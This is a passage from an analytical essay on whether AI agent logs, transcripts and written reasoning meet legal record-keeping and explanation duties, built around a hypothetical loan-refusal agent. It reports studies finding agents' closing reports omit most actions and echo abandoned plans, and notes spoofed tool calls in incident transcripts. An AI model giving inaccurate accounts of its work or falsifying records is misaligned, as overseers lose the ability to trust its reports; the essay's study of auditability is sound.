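The difference is easiest to see in the bank's record of the refusal. A strict version of each reading would require roughly the following.

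| Part of the record | Narrow reading | Purposive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Time and outcome of the run | Required | Required |
| Version of the model and harness | Probably required, to reveal substantial modifications | Required |
| Application form, credit file and layoffs page | A note that the agent read each one may be enough | The content, or a reliable way to retrieve it |
| Debt calculation | A note that the agent made the call may be enough | The figures and the result |
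| Written reasoning at step 6 | Not required | Required only if the decision cannot be reconstructed without it |

Several works adopt some form of the purposive reading. *ComplianceAtlas* treats these fields as mandatory: a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an operator identifier and risk flags. Article 12 lists none of them for a loan agent. *ComplianceAtlas* also identifies a gap where logs are not linked to the system's version in a way that makes results reproducible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* goes further on authority, holding that reconstructing the chain of authorisation becomes a legal obligation for high-risk agents, although it acknowledges that no regulation mandates the specific design requirements it proposes.

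*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies this kind of argument to work that people and AI systems do together. It argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors are "conformance-insufficient" for such work when it is high-risk. It attributes many serious failures to confusion between the people and the system, such as when nobody is sure who was responsible for the decision, a reviewer approves a result without checking it, or a misunderstanding goes uncorrected. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap.

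The paper proposes a minimum set of extra records that would show when authority passed between a person and the system, whether the system kept to its declared role, when people carried out checks, how misunderstandings arose and were corrected, and who was responsible for the final decision. It illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which a tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares.

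The practical point is sound, because if a loan officer had approved the bank's refusal, a log of only the approval would not show whether the officer had read the layoffs page or clicked a button after two seconds. But neither example can show that the Act requires these records. One is invented, and the other is a case under Canadian law about a customer-service chatbot, which would not normally be a high-risk system under the Act.

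The wording of Article 12 also counts against the paper's legal claim. Article 12(3) requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification. This requirement would be largely unnecessary if Article 12(2) already required every high-risk system to record human checks and who owned the final decision. A defender of the paper could reply that Article 12(3) sets contents "at a minimum" for one especially intrusive technology, so Article 12(2) could still require similar records where another system's purpose calls for them. That keeps the paper's interpretation possible, but it does not establish a general duty to keep interaction records.

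Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, makes the most developed textual case for the narrow reading, although he thinks ordinary logs are poor evidence. He argues that to support a legal finding, such as whether an agent's authority was valid when the agent used it, a record must classify events in legally relevant terms and show the relation on which the finding depends. In his example, one agent reads confidential deal documents and another sends messages to a trading desk, both with permission. A plain log lists both actions but cannot show whether information from the documents reached the desk.

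Janssen nevertheless finds no requirement in the wording of Article 12 to classify events or connect them in this way. He writes that a plain log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to support human oversight, so he regards Article 14 as the stronger basis for demanding better records. Even under Article 14, he claims only that a company cannot use a record to show that effective oversight was possible if the record lacks the information needed to answer the question at issue. His reading of Article 12 does not depend on his argument about plain logs, which is partly true by definition because he assumes that they lack the information in question. He has not yet reported results from the experiment he designed to test that argument.

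*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records language-model calls, including their inputs and outputs. The assessment in the paper found that the tool let the firm record events relevant to identifying risks and to post-market monitoring. It rated Article 12 as only partly met because the logs identified customer organisations but not the individuals who verified results. That requirement comes from Article 12(3), so the omission would be a gap only for a remote biometric identification system. The assessment did not treat the absence of recorded reasons as a gap.

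Many works that give Article 12 a broad reading also propose a log format or compliance tool of their own. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), for example, presents its format as going beyond "generic logging mandates" by specifying what people need to reconstruct a decision. It adds that a single log may not capture an agent's whole decision, because the evidence is spread across several logs.

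The better interpretation lies between the two readings. The narrow reading gives too little weight to the words "appropriate to the intended purpose". A log that showed only that the loan agent ran and refused would hardly let anyone trace the agent's functioning or notice that it was treating some applicants unfairly. For a system that decides on credit, the relevant events plausibly include what information the agent received, what its tools returned, what it decided and which version of the model it used. The text does not support a general requirement to keep every word of the context or record every human interaction.

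### Whether the Act requires recorded reasons

Neither reading of Article 12 requires a record of why the model acted. The article covers events, and a model's reason for acting is not an event that a harness can observe and record. The harness can record that the model wrote "Income appears unstable", but not whether that was the reason for the refusal. The purposive reading could require the bank to keep material from which an investigator might infer the reason, but the bank could fulfil that duty without anyone drawing the inference.

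The Act also does not single out the chain of thought for retention. A provider might have to keep it if, for instance, its risk controls depended on staff or software reading the reasoning for signs of discrimination, because a warning sign in that text would then be relevant to identifying a risk. Without such an arrangement, the bank could delete step 6 but keep the form, the credit file, the layoffs page, the calculation and the refusal, and it would have a good argument that it had complied. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question, and the Commission's promised guidance on the compliance duties could still favour a stricter view.

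Article 86 of the Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but it does not add to the list of events that the system must log.

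## Other laws that require records or reasons

The AI Act's logging articles require companies to record events. Other laws require them to give a particular person the reasons for a decision. A bank can meet the logging requirement by recording events automatically, but even with a perfect log it could fail to find out why it made a decision and explain that truthfully.

### Rights to an explanation in the EU

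Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems used in critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

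The article does not define the main elements, so a bank might argue that the outcome and the policy it applied are enough. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, holds that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. People would find that difficult unless the bank named the factors that counted against them.

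Article 86 formally applies already, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* does not list it among the postponed provisions. But like the AI Act's rules on monitoring and incident reports, it depends on the definition of high-risk systems, which has been postponed, so someone refused a loan in December 2026 probably cannot rely on it yet.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person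 can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 can apply to a company even when someone else makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in SCHUFA Holding, which concerned a credit-scoring company. The Court held that a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person scored.

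Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Before the AI Act's adoption, a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argued that the article could be useful even if the GDPR already contained a right to an explanation. Article 86 should help most when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer refused a loan after weighing the agent's recommendation, the decision would not be solely automated, but it would still have been taken on the basis of the agent's output.

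### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the main authority on what the GDPR requires a company to explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, the company went to court and argued that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

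The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It had also given her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. CK won in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

CK challenged that decision, and the next court asked an expert what CK would need to know. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

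The Court of Justice of the European Union held, without adopting this list, that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation. The Court added that, in a case like CK's, the national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

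A bank therefore could not meet this duty by sending an applicant the agent's transcript, because a transcript is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested giving a counterfactual instead, which would identify a cause in a way that a record of a single run does not. A scoring company can calculate the counterfactual from its formula, but a bank whose agent is a language model has no such formula and would have to test the model.

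The word "actually" also rules out an explanation that sounds reasonable but does not match what happened. The Court held that if the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company had to explain the difference.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore found that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied people access where it would compromise a trade secret. If a bank's agent runs on a rented model, a judge could see confidential details of the system that the applicant cannot, but the bank cannot hand over text that the model's supplier never gave it.

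### Adverse-action notices in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US creditor that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice. The creditor must give its specific principal reasons, either in the notice or when the applicant asks for them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) quotes the requirement that these reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

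In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular on how this test applies to AI. It stated that creditors could pick reasons from the regulation's sample form only if those reasons reflected the factors they had actually relied on. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025. Guda and colleagues point out that the accuracy requirement is in the regulation itself, and that the agency's 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

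Those amendments, which took effect on 21 July 2026, removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group. A lender whose agent gave weight to postcodes may no longer face that kind of claim under the federal act, although state laws can still allow it. But if the postcode was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender would still have to say so.

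Regulation B also generally requires creditors to keep the application, the recorded information they used to evaluate it, and the notice for 25 months. For the loan agent, that information would plausibly include the page about layoffs, so the regulation gives the bank a clearer reason to keep the page's content than anything in Article 12 of the AI Act does.

### What one lender's logs lacked

Guda and colleagues report on agents that handled know-your-customer checks, which establish who an applicant is, for a US consumer credit product. The agent frameworks logged enough for debugging, but without additional software, none produced a record of each decision that could support an adverse-action notice.

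The main problem was that the logs recorded tool calls without connecting them to the applicant's case, so an auditor who started from a refusal could not reliably find the documents and policy checks behind it. The team added the case number to every tool call, which required changing every tool's interface. It also had to record the messages agents sent to one another, because one agent might retrieve the document that determined another's recommendation. After these changes, internal auditors could use the case number to recover the whole chain of tool calls.

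In another case, the lender's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent kept applying it because nobody had yet approved the new policy for its database. Internal auditors caught the error, which the agent's monitoring had missed. Tracing such a mistake requires a log that identifies which version of the policy the agent retrieved.

The evidence comes from a single deployment. The paper does not name the frameworks, and the lender's records are confidential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a broader review that draws on 89 sources, reached the compatible conclusion that few documented deployments reliably make an agent's actions traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterward.

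Linking the records also does not guarantee that the stated reasons are accurate. Guda and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their software marks a case as complete only if its record meets five conditions. One is that an auditor can recover the tools, policy and factors behind the decision. But the component that makes the decision also supplies the list of factors, and it can use a language model. If the model writes the list, the list is no better evidence than the loan agent's remark about unstable income.

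They also describe a check that compares the recorded factors with those the policy calls for. It could flag a refusal that cited something outside the policy, but not one that cited a permitted factor while depending on a different one.

### State and Asian rules

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and that it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The state attorney general still had to write detailed rules. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), submitted in October for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the draft kept the January date although the final rules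 would appear only shortly before it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that materially influences decisions in fields such as lending, employment, housing and insurance. Companies that use it must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after each decision. The statute's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of significant changes made to reduce risk. These records describe the system, and a company could keep all of them without recording what an agent did in a particular run.

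The same law requires companies to give consumers a notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The notice must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and explain how to request further details, such as the system's version and the types and sources of personal data it used. The statute does not expressly require the company to tell the consumer which factors produced the result. But if the consumer requests human review, which companies must offer where commercially reasonable, the reviewer must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output".

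California's employment regulations on automated-decision systems, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep for four years the data that these systems use and produce. They do not require an employer to explain a rejection to the applicant.

The privacy rules begin on 1 January 2027 and also cover lending. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that people will be able to ask how a system processed their information to generate its output, and how the business used that output. The rules apply only if the business decides without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

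South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and treats loan screening as a high-impact use. Companies must keep documents showing what they did to make a high-impact system safe and reliable. They must also plan how to explain its results and the main criteria behind them, as far as this is technically feasible. The feasibility condition could weaken this duty considerably for language models, since a company might argue that nobody can tell which criteria the model applied.

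Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, also from January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends limiting what agents can access, requiring human approval at important points and monitoring agents in use.

| Law or framework | Status in December 2026 | Scope | What the organisation must keep or explain | Retention period | Are reasons required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Apply to credit scoring from December 2027 | High-risk systems | Logs of relevant events | At least six months | No |
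| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally applies, with little effect before December 2027 | Decisions based on output from most Annex III systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | Yes |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | In force | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | None in these articles | Yes |
| Regulation B | In force | Credit applications | Information used in the evaluation; specific principal reasons | Generally 25 months | Yes |
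| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Technology that materially influences consequential decisions | Compliance records; a notice of the system's role | At least three years | Not expressly to the consumer |
| California employment regulations | In force | Automated employment decisions | Data the system used and produced | Four years | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | High-impact systems | Safety documents; a plan for explaining results | None in the Act itself | Yes, where technically feasible |
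| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Published, voluntary | Organisations that use agents | Recommended controls and monitoring | None | No |

### The explanations the bank would owe

The GDPR covers the hypothetical loan refusal because the agent decided alone. If the applicant asked for an explanation, the bank could use the log to say that the agent consulted the application form, the credit file and news about the applicant's employer, and that the debt payments were within the bank's limit. The bank would also have to explain what led to the refusal, but on that point the log shows only that the agent wrote "Income appears unstable".

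To give the kind of counterfactual the Court suggested, the bank might say that the agent would probably have approved the same application from someone with a different employer. The Court referred to changes in personal data. A news page about layoffs may not be the applicant's personal data, but the employer's name on the form is, so the bank could describe the influence of the layoffs in terms of a different employer. But it would have to test the agent before saying so.

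The GDPR therefore requires more than the sequence of steps. The applicant is entitled to know the principles the agent applied, and if the bank cites its credit policy, that explanation also covers the question of authority. The suggested counterfactual addresses the question of cause. The question of reason also matters, because the Court held that the right to contest a decision does not fully serve its purpose if people cannot first understand "the reasons which led to that decision".

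If the bank had refused the same loan in the United States, a notice based on the agent's written reasoning would cite unstable income. That would be accurate if the layoffs led to the refusal. If the missed card payment did, the bank should cite the applicant's credit history, and if the postcode did, it should cite the postcode. The bank could not list everything in the agent's context, even if the agent had considered it all, because the applicant is entitled to the principal reasons. To identify those, the bank would need evidence about what caused the refusal.

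The notice must state the real ground for a refusal, even if the credit policy did not allow it. If an applicant was refused for unstable income and no clause in the policy allowed that, citing a permitted ground instead would make the notice inaccurate.

A bank could support both explanations more easily if it used the model only to collect facts and had ordinary software apply a fixed rule, such as refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. The model might still supply a wrong figure, but the log would show which rule produced the refusal. The hypothetical bank instead lets the model weigh the evidence, so the bank can explain the refusal accurately only if it can find out how the model used that evidence.

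## What transcripts and tool logs can establish

To find out how its agent used the evidence, the bank would start with the transcript and the tool log. These records seem best suited to showing which steps the agent took and in what order (sequence), and which instruction or permission it acted under (authority). The bank can use them to answer those questions only if they omit nothing relevant (completeness), nobody has altered them (integrity), and they contain the facts the answer depends on (answerability). A log can have any one of these properties without the others.

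### Events the log leaves out

Audit logs can miss actions even in a widely used commercial product. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how a security researcher noticed in July 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the problem on 17 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*.

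Besides running tool calls, a harness may condense old text when the context fills up, save notes for later runs, pass a task to another agent, or return to an earlier point after an error. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that logs of tool calls omit these steps, although each can change what the agent does next. They cite a test in which software that condensed long contexts kept, on average, only 17% of the restrictions users had set. Suppose the bank's credit policy told the agent to disregard news reports, and a summary dropped that instruction. The tool log would still show the agent loading the policy, so a reader would assume that the model had the instruction when it refused the loan.

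Shah and Kathrotia propose a fuller record with an entry for each of these steps, including where the text came from and what a summary dropped. They compared it with two simpler records on 240 test runs. In half the runs, they introduced a fault, such as a lost user instruction or an old approval that the agent reused after going back.

| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
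|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry's format for generative AI | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The researchers designed their format to expose the same kinds of faults they inserted into the runs, and they have not yet tested it on agents deployed in companies. The comparison is good evidence of what tool logs lack, but it does not show how often the missing information would matter.

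Even a full copy of the text sent to the model can omit something that influenced its decision. Servers often store the results of calculations on earlier text in a cache to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia describe research in which a harness abandoned part of a run and removed that part's text from the next request, but the cache stayed on the server. The leftover data changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases. Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly where the server keeps a session open across the interruption. A bank that rents its model may be unable to check for leftover data, because commercial services can hide the state of the cache.

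Records of permission are especially patchy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found no timestamps in the public collections of agent runs it examined. Only 0.6% of runs in STAC, a collection of attacks on agents, contained an approval. In 52.5% of runs in τ-bench, a test built around conversations with users, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. These approvals were ordinary sentences in the conversation, because none of the 26 tools recorded approvals. The paper proposes twelve fields for every event, including a time and an approval number. Companies' logs may be better than research datasets, but *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that a dashboard of prompts and tool names can fail an audit if it omits approvals and the identity of whoever made each call.

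*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found a similar pattern. Existing systems usually record individual model and tool calls in detail, but they record reasoning, permissions and messages between agents less consistently. Analysts can try to infer the missing parts later, but they cannot faithfully recover evidence that the system did not capture during the run.

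### What the agent's own report adds

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' closing reports mention only about 9% of their actions, which limits the reports' use to someone who finds the log incomplete or too long. The coding sessions they studied contained 355,942 tool calls. They compared the plan the agent wrote before acting, the tool log and the closing report in sessions that had all three. To make the records comparable, they sorted planned steps, actions and claims into six broad types, such as reading a file, writing one or running a command.

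The researchers tested how much a reader could recover from a report alone by giving each report to a language model, asking it to list the types of action the report implied, and scoring the list against the log. The score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong items, averaged 0.20. Short reports can hardly score higher, even when they are accurate. If a report of a 59-action session yielded five actions, all correct, it would score only 0.16. The low average therefore shows that the reports lack detail, but it does not show that they are false.

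On average, agents abandoned about 28% of the types of step in their plans. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more the order of events in its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (correlation 0.55). Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers defined their measures, because a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order. The definitions do not explain why, in the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work the agent did. Investigators should therefore be most careful with a report's account of the sequence when the agent departed from its plan. The study does not show that the models intended to mislead anyone.

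The language model that judged the reports' claims was too lenient for the researchers to rely on its error rate. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, agreement had a kappa of 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model found support in the log for 67% of the claims, while the hand coding found support for 36%. The 9% figure still holds, because a lenient judge can only err by matching too many claims to actions. But a company that plans to have one model check another's reports against the logs should first compare the checking model's verdicts with hand coding.

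### Joining logs from several agents

The loan log is relatively easy to read because one agent did everything. A bank might instead use one agent to assess the credit file, another to research the employer and a third to decide. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a credit application in which one agent stores its assessment, including the applicant's scores and its reasoning, in its own database. That record can be complete for that agent and still contain nothing about how another agent used the assessment.

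*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives three reasons why logs from different agents are hard to join. Investigators have to match events from agents that work at the same time and use different log formats. Agents in the middle of a chain may shorten or drop the task a person approved before it reaches the last agent. Some logs may also be gone when the investigation begins, for example if one company deletes its records after six months while another keeps them for years.

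A shared case number helps with the matching, as it did for the US lender that added one to every tool call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier as well. If the bank ran 20 identical copies of its research agent, the agent's name alone would not show which copy found the layoffs page.

Someone also has to keep the identifiers consistent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. That works well inside one bank, but across several companies there may be no such operator with access to all the logs.

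*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and instructions were in use and who approved them. The researchers say that in many real deployments this information is scattered across development tools, configuration files and email threads. They propose shared identifiers and event formats because no single organisation controls a language model from training to daily use.

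*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a way to preserve at least the link between two organisations. The first organisation's agent signs its request and attaches a certificate of identity. The second organisation checks the signature and, if it allows the request, records the action in its own log. That log identifies the agent that made the request, but an investigator who wants to know what led to the request still needs the first organisation's records.

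This weakness matters most when establishing who authorised an action. According to a 2026 industry survey cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. In the rest, a known agent might act with a valid password without anyone being able to tell whose instruction it was following.

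### How a hash chain protects a log

Suppose the bank's log is complete, but the refusal later turns out to have breached the bank's policy. Someone at the bank then has a motive to change the log. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable.

The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing even one character produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

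hash of an entry = H(content of the entry + hash of the previous entry)

H is the hash function. The example below uses three entries from the loan log, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones. The first entry has no predecessor, so it starts from a fixed value.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42:07, web search, page about layoffs | 0000 | 7c3a |
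| 2 | 10:42:15, calculator, debt ratio 31% | 7c3a | 11ab |
| 3 | 10:42:22, refusal, confirmation number | 11ab | e90d |

When the run ends, the recording software signs the last hash, e90d, with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that value.

Now suppose an employee changes the debt ratio from 31% to 43%, so that the refusal appears to follow from the bank's 40% limit. An auditor can detect the change in the following way:

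1. The auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets 58f2.
2. Entry 3 still contains 11ab, so the two entries no longer fit together.
3. If the employee also changes entry 3 to contain 58f2, the hash of entry 3 changes too.
4. The new hash does not match the signed value, and the employee cannot sign the new one without the private key.

Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain, because entry 3 would refer to a missing hash. Deleting the last entry can be harder to detect. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, for example, the organisation signs every entry, so someone could cut off the end and leave a shorter log with valid signatures. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the developer of a logging tool, suggests numbering the entries and adding a marker at the end. An auditor who finds entries 0 and 2 then knows entry 1 is missing. But an action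 the recorder never captured would not get a number, so it would leave no gap.

The signature stops the employee but not the bank, which holds the key and could rebuild the whole chain. *Right to History* acknowledges the same limit in its own system: someone with full control of the computer can alter the stored entries and rebuild the log. The system uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the entire log. This makes checking much quicker. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000 takes only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

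The remedy is to give that single hash to someone outside the organisation. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish it on a blockchain, a public ledger that the bank could not rewrite on its own, so the bank can no longer change the entries the hash covers without detection. They put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events if the system publishes a hash after every 100 events. They have so far tested the system only on artificial workloads.

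None of this shows that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. The model supplied the €3,000 income used in the debt calculation. If the applicant earned €2,000, the true ratio was 46.5% and the chain preserved a wrong number. An agent may also falsify what goes into the record. Investigators found spoofed tool calls in some transcripts from a July 2026 security incident.

### Signing the record of a whole case

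Kainan and Hershman call their proposed format Agentic Process Evidence. It connects an outcome, such as a code change or a closed support case, to the agent sessions that produced it. For the loan refusal, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Recording software writes the prompt, the available reasoning, and each tool call and result to a session log, with the time of each event.
2. After the refusal, the software calculates a hash of the complete log.
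3. It writes a statement that names the application, the outcome, the harness, the accountable person or team, and the log's location and hash. The statement can also list the model, the tools and the policy documents, with a hash for each document.
4. It signs the statement and stores it with the log, where the agent cannot change either.
5. An auditor starts from the application number, finds the statement, checks the signature, fetches the log and recalculates its hash.

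The hash of the credit policy would help with the authority question because it would show the auditor exactly which version the bank had given the agent, but the field is optional.

The paper's closest example to a loan refusal is an invented customer-service case in which an agent denies a refund. According to its summary, the agent applied a 14-day refund policy. A valid signature would show who produced that summary and that nobody had changed it since, but the agent could still have denied the refund for another reason. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature does not show that a statement's claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact, and that it does not stop anyone from deleting the record. They describe how the parts should work together but report no results from a deployment.

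Signatures are similarly limited as evidence of permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes proof that someone's key authorised an action from proof that the person intended it. A bank manager may have signed an instruction to process loan applications without expecting the agent to reject applicants because of news about their employers.

### Whether the record can answer the question

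A complete and intact log can still lack the information needed to settle a dispute. Janssen gives a test for this that covers only yes-or-no questions about particular events. A record answers a question if some procedure could work out the correct answer from the record. No such procedure exists if two histories would leave the same record but require different answers.

This test is why he requires a record to classify events in legal terms, such as "protected data", and to show the relation at issue, such as whether one message was derived from another. He says both are necessary but not sufficient, since the classifications in a record can be false.

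In his example of the deal documents and the trading desk, the question is whether an information barrier held, meaning a rule that keeps confidential information about a deal away from a firm's traders. Call the agent that reads the documents A and the one that messages the traders B. With some invented details, two histories are possible:

- Agent A reads that one company plans to buy another and saves a note about it. Agent B reads the note and tells the traders to buy shares in the target.
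- Agent A reads the same document, but agent B bases the same message on a public newspaper article.

A log that lists only the two permitted actions, A's reading and B's sending, is identical in both cases, even though the firm broke the rule only in the first. To tell the cases apart, the record must link the document to the note and the note to the message. It must also identify the document as confidential and the desk as barred from receiving such information. An investigator can then look for a path from the document to the desk.

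Recording the relation at the time seems more important than recording the classification. The firm could look up later which documents were confidential if it keeps a dated list, but it could not look up which note agent B had read. Janssen allows the record to carry the classification in a "functionally equivalent form", which may cover such a list.

The relation is also harder to record for a language model than the example suggests. A harness can log that the note was in agent B's context when B wrote the message, but not whether the note affected what B wrote. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends logging how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions, but a harness cannot observe that influence. The firm could treat every message written with the note in context as a breach, which is a sensible precaution but would count cases in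 which agent B ignored the note. Under a stricter definition, the barrier is breached if B's message would have been different had the confidential information been different. As Janssen notes, that definition involves comparing runs, so a plain log of one run cannot show whether a breach occurred.

Janssen's planned experiment, which has no reported results yet, will give three groups of experts the same cases. The first group will see a plain log, the second will also see the links between events, and the third will see both the links and legal classifications. If the first group does as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion is false or trivial in that setting.

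Janssen points out that a log of an agent using a permission does not show whether the permission was valid then. The record must show who granted it, what it covered, and whether anyone had withdrawn it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that a reviewer should be able to check this from the record alone, without repeating the run or consulting current permissions. When several agents contribute to a decision, the record should also show which agent passed authority to which, what each one read, and which results they combined.

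### What the loan log settles

The bank's log of the refusal establishes the order of events if it has no gaps, it includes the credit policy and the permissions in force at 10:42:22, and an outside party holds its hash. An auditor can then use the confirmation number to check in the decision system that the refusal took effect.

The log also settles most of the authority question, because it shows whether the bank had allowed the agent to refuse applications and which rules the agent had to follow. Someone still has to interpret those rules, for example to decide whether layoffs at an employer count as unstable income. A rule against considering postcodes would be harder to apply, because the log shows that the postcode was in the context but not whether it affected the decision. An auditor would have to establish what caused the decision before judging whether the agent had obeyed the rule.

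The log can only narrow down the possible causes of the agent's action. The agent could not have acted on a news page it never received, but it did receive the layoffs page, the postcode and the missed payment, so any of these could have influenced its action. Wang and colleagues similarly say in their review that records of a run can identify plausible sources of a failure but do not establish that changing one of those sources would have changed the outcome.

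The log does not establish the reason for the refusal either. The only stated reason is in the text the model wrote at step 6.

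## Whether written reasoning shows the actual reasons

At step 6 of the loan run, the agent wrote "Income appears unstable", and it then refused the loan. The bank might offer that line as the reason for the refusal, since the model wrote it immediately before acting and an applicant's income plainly matters to a lender. Doing so assumes three things:

1. The bank can obtain the text the model generated and keep it.
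2. The reasoning behind the refusal took place in that text.
3. The text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the factors that actually produced the refusal.

If all three were true, a log that included the chain of thought would record the model's reason, which the rest of the transcript and the tool log cannot provide. Each is true of some models on some tasks. The evidence is least favourable for decisions like the loan agent's, which require little reasoning and depend on material the agent retrieved with its tools.

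### Who can see the text

Whether the bank can log the reasoning depends mainly on who runs the model. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so the bank could run one on its own servers and log all of its reasoning text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) explains that DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and the OLMo-Think models all expose this text.

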